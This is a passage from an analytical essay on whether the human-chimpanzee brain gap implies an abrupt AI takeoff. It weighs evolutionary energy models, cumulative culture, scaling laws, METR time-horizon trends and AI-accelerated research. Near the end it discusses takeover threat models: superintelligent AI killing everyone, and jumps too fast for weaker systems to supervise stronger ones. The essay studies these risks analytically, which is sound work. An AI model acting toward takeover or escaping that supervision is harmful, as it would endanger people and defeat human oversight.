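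A small model shows how much follows from this. Let $E$ be the body's energy budget, $B$ the part that goes to the brain, and $a$ the amount of thinking that a unit of energy buys. Suppose that fitness is $W(aB) + V(E-B)$, where $W$ is the value of thinking and $V$ the value of everything else. At the balance point,

$$a\,W'(aB) = V'(E-B).$$

Better algorithms raise $a$. If the value of thinking grows as a logarithm, the left side equals $1/B$ whatever $a$ is, so the brain stays the same size. If returns diminish faster than that, the brain shrinks. If they diminish more slowly, as with a square root, it grows, so larger brains are consistent with diminishing returns. Yudkowsky concludes that we can infer very little from the record about how much a larger brain achieves when its algorithms stay the same.

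The inference also depends on what else was changing, because in the model a richer diet raises $E$ and enlarges the brain even if its algorithms don't improve. The model also includes only reproductive fitness, which is a poor measure of intellect, since someone as brilliant as John von Neumann had only one child.

Yudkowsky considers whether the benefits of brain size are limited, since brains grew only fourfold. Difficult childbirth could explain why heads did not grow further, but some people have larger heads than average without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. Either larger brains no longer added much ability, or people with more ability no longer had many more descendants, and fossils are not enough to tell which.

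### Culture as a rival explanation

Many researchers who study human evolution attribute much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that build up over generations because individuals learn from one another.

The most cited experiment is by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach something, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third.

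A child of that age already has a brain more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's. If size alone improved reasoning in general, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. But the comparison is imperfect, because the children's brains were still developing, and human experimenters ran the social tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at the physical tasks, but they have had more time to mature and many years of learning from others.

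Anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the broader case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. The explorers ran short of food in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local plant, without preparing it as the local people did, and grew weaker. Their brains were as large as the local people's, but they lacked the knowledge those people had built up over generations.

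Henrich also offers a toy model with two imaginary populations. "Geniuses" have a 10% chance of making a certain invention in their lifetime, but each has only one friend to learn from. "Butterflies" have a 0.1% chance, but each has ten friends. Anyone who has not made the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from each friend who knows it. Among the geniuses, the share $q$ who end up with the invention satisfies

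$$q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5\,q,$$

which gives about 18%. Among the butterflies, the share is about 99.9%. A hundredfold advantage in inventiveness loses to a tenfold advantage in friends. Henrich chose the numbers to make the point, but they show how a modest change in sociability could look like a huge change in intelligence.

In 2012 simulations by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, small improvements in how accurately individuals copied one another were enough to start skills accumulating, while the rate of entirely new inventions made little difference. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, it takes $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average for someone to fail. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% brings it to 100. A small change in individuals could therefore have greatly increased what the species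 achieved, without a leap in anyone's intelligence.

One reply is that culture needs capable brains. Yudkowsky imagines linking chimpanzees' brains by computer so they could pass skills directly to one another, and argues that they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Accurate copying also requires memory, attention and some grasp of what the teacher is trying to do, all of which may improve with brain size. If so, the copying result partly supports the brain scaling argument, because a somewhat larger brain might have made copying accurate enough for skills to accumulate.

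But that kind of gain might happen only once. If the great benefit of a larger brain was that it made cumulative culture possible, a still larger brain cannot make it possible again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over the threshold, since people cannot copy a complete skill from one mind to another. He adds that the printing press improved the sharing of knowledge long after speech and writing, and that its effects seem to have been at least as large. He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but doubts that such a young species has already crossed them all. That is a plausible guess, but nobody has observed the remaining thresholds, and it gives no reason to expect the next one after another fourfold increase in brain size.

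Brain size and language may also have reinforced each other. A chimpanzee learns mostly from its own experience, and Davidson notes that humans spend at most about twice as long learning. But language lets a person draw on the condensed experience of everyone who came before. This makes a larger brain more useful because there is more to learn, and a larger brain can in turn sustain a richer language, which can pass on more. In the energy model, growing culture would raise the value of thinking and so favour a larger brain, even if language made the difference in the first place. On this view, there may be no fixed answer to how much of the gap is due to size, because the effects of size and language depend on each other.

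## Would larger AI systems jump in the same way?

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks human progress looks so abrupt because evolution selected apes for leaving descendants, not for building technology. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that whatever a process optimises tends to change gradually, while its side effects can change very fast. Technology was a side effect of evolution, but AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts infers that someone selecting for humanlike success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable.

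Christiano adds that the more likely this explanation was beforehand, the less we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose that if intelligence has no built-in threshold, selection for other things would still open a gap as wide as the one between chimpanzees and humans with probability $p$. A threshold can at most make that gap certain, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the gap multiplies the odds of a threshold by at most $1/p$. Someone who puts $p$ at one half and starts with a 20% chance of a threshold should end no higher than 33%.

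In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo doubts both halves of the argument. He gives only a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Evolution may have missed such changes because the first speaker would have had no one to talk to. But altruism evolved despite a similar obstacle, probably by starting among relatives. Culture might instead be of little use to an animal until its memory, copying and social groups are good enough, and then even a breeder selecting for culture would see it increase suddenly.

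Ngo gives a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). If developers overlook an idea while their computing power keeps growing, the eventual jump may be larger because they will have more hardware when they adopt it.

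Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "overlooking" is the wrong word for what evolution did. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of the mathematical practice. The student's algebra improves abruptly, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics. Shah would expect continuous progress even from developers as clumsy as evolution, so long as they judged their systems by usefulness.

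Shah and Ngo disagree about a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects a much smoother path than the human one, provided the breeders also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards a path about as abrupt as ours.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021, in a commentary published with a discussion between him and Christiano. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and evolution selected no animal for any of them. He argued that humans can do it because a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to work on everything else too. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes, so he concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up many fields at once. As an example, he pointed out that no other primate can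 drive a car, even with ten times a human's accident rate.

He concedes that the curve should look somewhat different when developers optimise for generality, and that AI training picks up broad but shallow abilities more readily than evolution does. The human case shows that a small step from a chimpanzee's brain can bring great generality, but AI developers are not starting from such a brain. Their systems wrote passable prose on almost any subject long before they could do a day's work unaided. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since Yudkowsky had not expected weaker systems to matter much economically, but he thinks this evidence shifts the odds by only about two to one.

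### Gains that developers have not yet taken

AI Impacts' other objection is that developers would already have bought any hardware that offered outsized gains for little money. This objection does not depend on any view about evolution. If it is right, a jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, for example because someone finds an algorithm that uses hardware far better than earlier ones did.

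Developers have behaved much as the objection predicts, but they have increased size in large steps. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 120 times as many as GPT-2, which equals more than three successive fourfold increases like the one from chimpanzees to humans. So the objection does not guarantee small increments, but it does mean that if a fourfold increase were generally enough for a leap like the human one, developers have already had several chances to see it.

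Parameter counts also understate the growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), because developers usually train larger models on more data. Some of this growth came from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to AI, and that share cannot keep rising forever. If progress comes to depend more on new algorithms, the hardware objection will be a weaker argument against a jump.

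In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope estimates that a brain makes about two learning updates a second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in the same time. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than genes change.

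Pope argues that AI has no comparable untapped reserve. Developers put most of their compute into training one large model, rather than training millions of models, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. New models start from scratch, but each leading model uses several times more compute than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier training would add fairly little.

This argument is convincing about the store that culture released, but it can't rule out others. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that something may "click" once developers fix these problems. A model that solves a problem for one user and then forgets the solution is at least loosely like an animal whose learning dies with it, although developers can already train the next model on records of such work. Pope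 himself thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

### From a larger brain to a larger training run

Davidson uses the chimpanzee comparison without assuming any jump. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Under "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule named after a DeepMind language model, developers increase both in the same proportion. A model with three times the parameters therefore also gets three times the data:

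$$3 \times 3 = 9 \approx 10.$$

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson therefore converts a threefold difference in brain size into about ten times more training compute. The true requirement might be smaller, because humans learn for at most about twice as long as chimpanzees, and the same calculation then gives only a three- to sixfold difference between the species.

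Yet Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 10,000, meaning that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms. His guess is a thousand times larger than the chimpanzee comparison suggests, mainly because AI abilities are uneven. An AI system can memorise enormous amounts and never gets tired, so it may do a fifth of the economy's tasks while being very bad at others. Davidson expected language models to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. Machines have also replaced most of the work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, though these machines are far from able to do every task.

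The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms often need decades to reorganise work around a machine that can do only some of them. AI that can readily do 20% of tasks might therefore arrive late, shortly before AI that can do the rest.

The difference between tenfold and 10,000-fold matters a lot for takeoff speed. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, put the existing pace at around 15-fold a year. At a constant rate, the two steps would take:

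| Yearly growth in effective compute | Tenfold step | 10,000-fold step |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 5.7 years |
| 15-fold | 10 months | 3.4 years |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 2 years |

Greenblatt also compared what tenfold growth buys in brains and in language models, first in a 2025 discussion of "Foom & Doom", in which Steven Byrnes argues for a sudden takeoff, and then in his own essay for Redwood Research. For brains, he assumes that one standard deviation of brain size is about 12% of volume and goes with 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. If compute is proportional to volume, a tenfold increase gives

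$$0.3 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.12} \approx 6$$

standard deviations. If a tenfold larger brain is more like a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it corresponds to a hundredfold increase in compute, and each tenfold step gives only 3. With the correlation of 0.24 from Pietschnig and colleagues, the two figures fall to about 4.9 and 2.4.

For language models, Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which he estimates had 10 to 30 times more effective compute. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations of human scores on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Overall, he estimates a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute.

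At that rate, Davidson's tenfold step would take a model from the level of an average test taker to about the 84th percentile. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between chimpanzee and human. So on this evidence the transfer premise is right that language models gain from scale, but they gain several times less than the extrapolation for brains implies. Greenblatt thinks AI's returns may move closer to the brain's as it becomes superhuman. He can imagine gains of four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, enough to cross the human range in months or weeks.

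The figure for brains is the less reliable of the two because it has the same weakness as Davidson's IQ extrapolation. Greenblatt gives it limited weight, partly because people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better-working. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that AI systems usually have to be many times larger to improve noticeably, while human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two or so. If brains followed the same laws and only size mattered, people should be almost equally intelligent. They are not, which fits the weak link between brain volume and IQ.

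### What scaling has shown so far

The best evidence of smoothness is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss $L$ typically falls with training compute $C$ along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the part that no amount of compute removes. If $b$ were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the rest by about 11%, with no step anywhere. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, states that the company reliably predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

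People care about a model's abilities rather than its loss, though, and researchers disagree about whether particular abilities appear abruptly as models grow. They disagree partly about scoring. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$. As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Marking only the final answer would therefore make steady improvement in the individual steps look sudden. But the abruptness is not merely an illusion, because someone who needs the right answer cares whether the final answer is correct.

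The most closely watched measure of useful ability is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they had earlier doubled every seven months, or grown a little over threefold a year.

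This is clearly a steeper trend, but it does not look like a discontinuity. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. Those 4.8 doublings took 20 months instead of the 33 they would have taken at the old rate. This put progress about 13 months ahead of the old trend, and the gain came from many successive models. In AI Impacts' rare cases, a single advance was worth ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

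Measuring a jump in years of progress sets an odd threshold for a field that moves this fast. At the old rate, a ten-year jump from a one-hour horizon would reach tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. At the present rate, even a two-year jump would multiply the horizon a hundredfold, which could easily make it unworkable to supervise each system with a slightly weaker one. In 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a new paradigm or a sudden batch of algorithmic progress would produce a jump of at least two years' progress before AI could fully automate AI research.

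The choice of scale also affects how progress looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A burst of progress on METR's chart could partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty rises little. The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

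It is less clear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

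The closest thing to a recent jump in AI progress came with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several possible trend lines on four measures. On three, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times faster than that of other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

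Epoch AI links the change to more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and to more computation when answering. These are changes in how developers train and use a model, so they offer little evidence that greater size would cause a jump. They fit Ngo's worry better, since a fairly simple change had a large effect. By contrast, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps.

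AI's contribution to AI research now looks like a likelier source of rapid change than size. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this contribution at the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as about twice the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's view that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

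In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judged it much more likely that AI research would soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

### Thresholds without a jump in the inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares do not find smooth curves reassuring. In their supplement, they respond to METR's exponential trend with the example of bacteria that double every hour, which stay invisible for a day or two and then cover the dish within hours. They also point out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program, shocked people when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, even though researchers can draw a gradual curve of the progress that led to its win.

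They openly acknowledge that we can learn little from the comparison with chimpanzees. Language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors, but AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, so neither has to be a threshold for AI. The missing piece could be memory, the ability to build better AI, or something nobody is watching for. They infer that a threshold could be close, which is a fair warning. But not knowing where thresholds lie is equally compatible with there being none nearby, and it gives no reason to single out a model three or four times larger.

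They also say that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI keeps improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses humans at predicting and steering the world. They see thresholds as a reason to act early, because there may be little time left by the time AI is slightly better than people at every mental task. A steep but continuous rise would be a reason to act early too.
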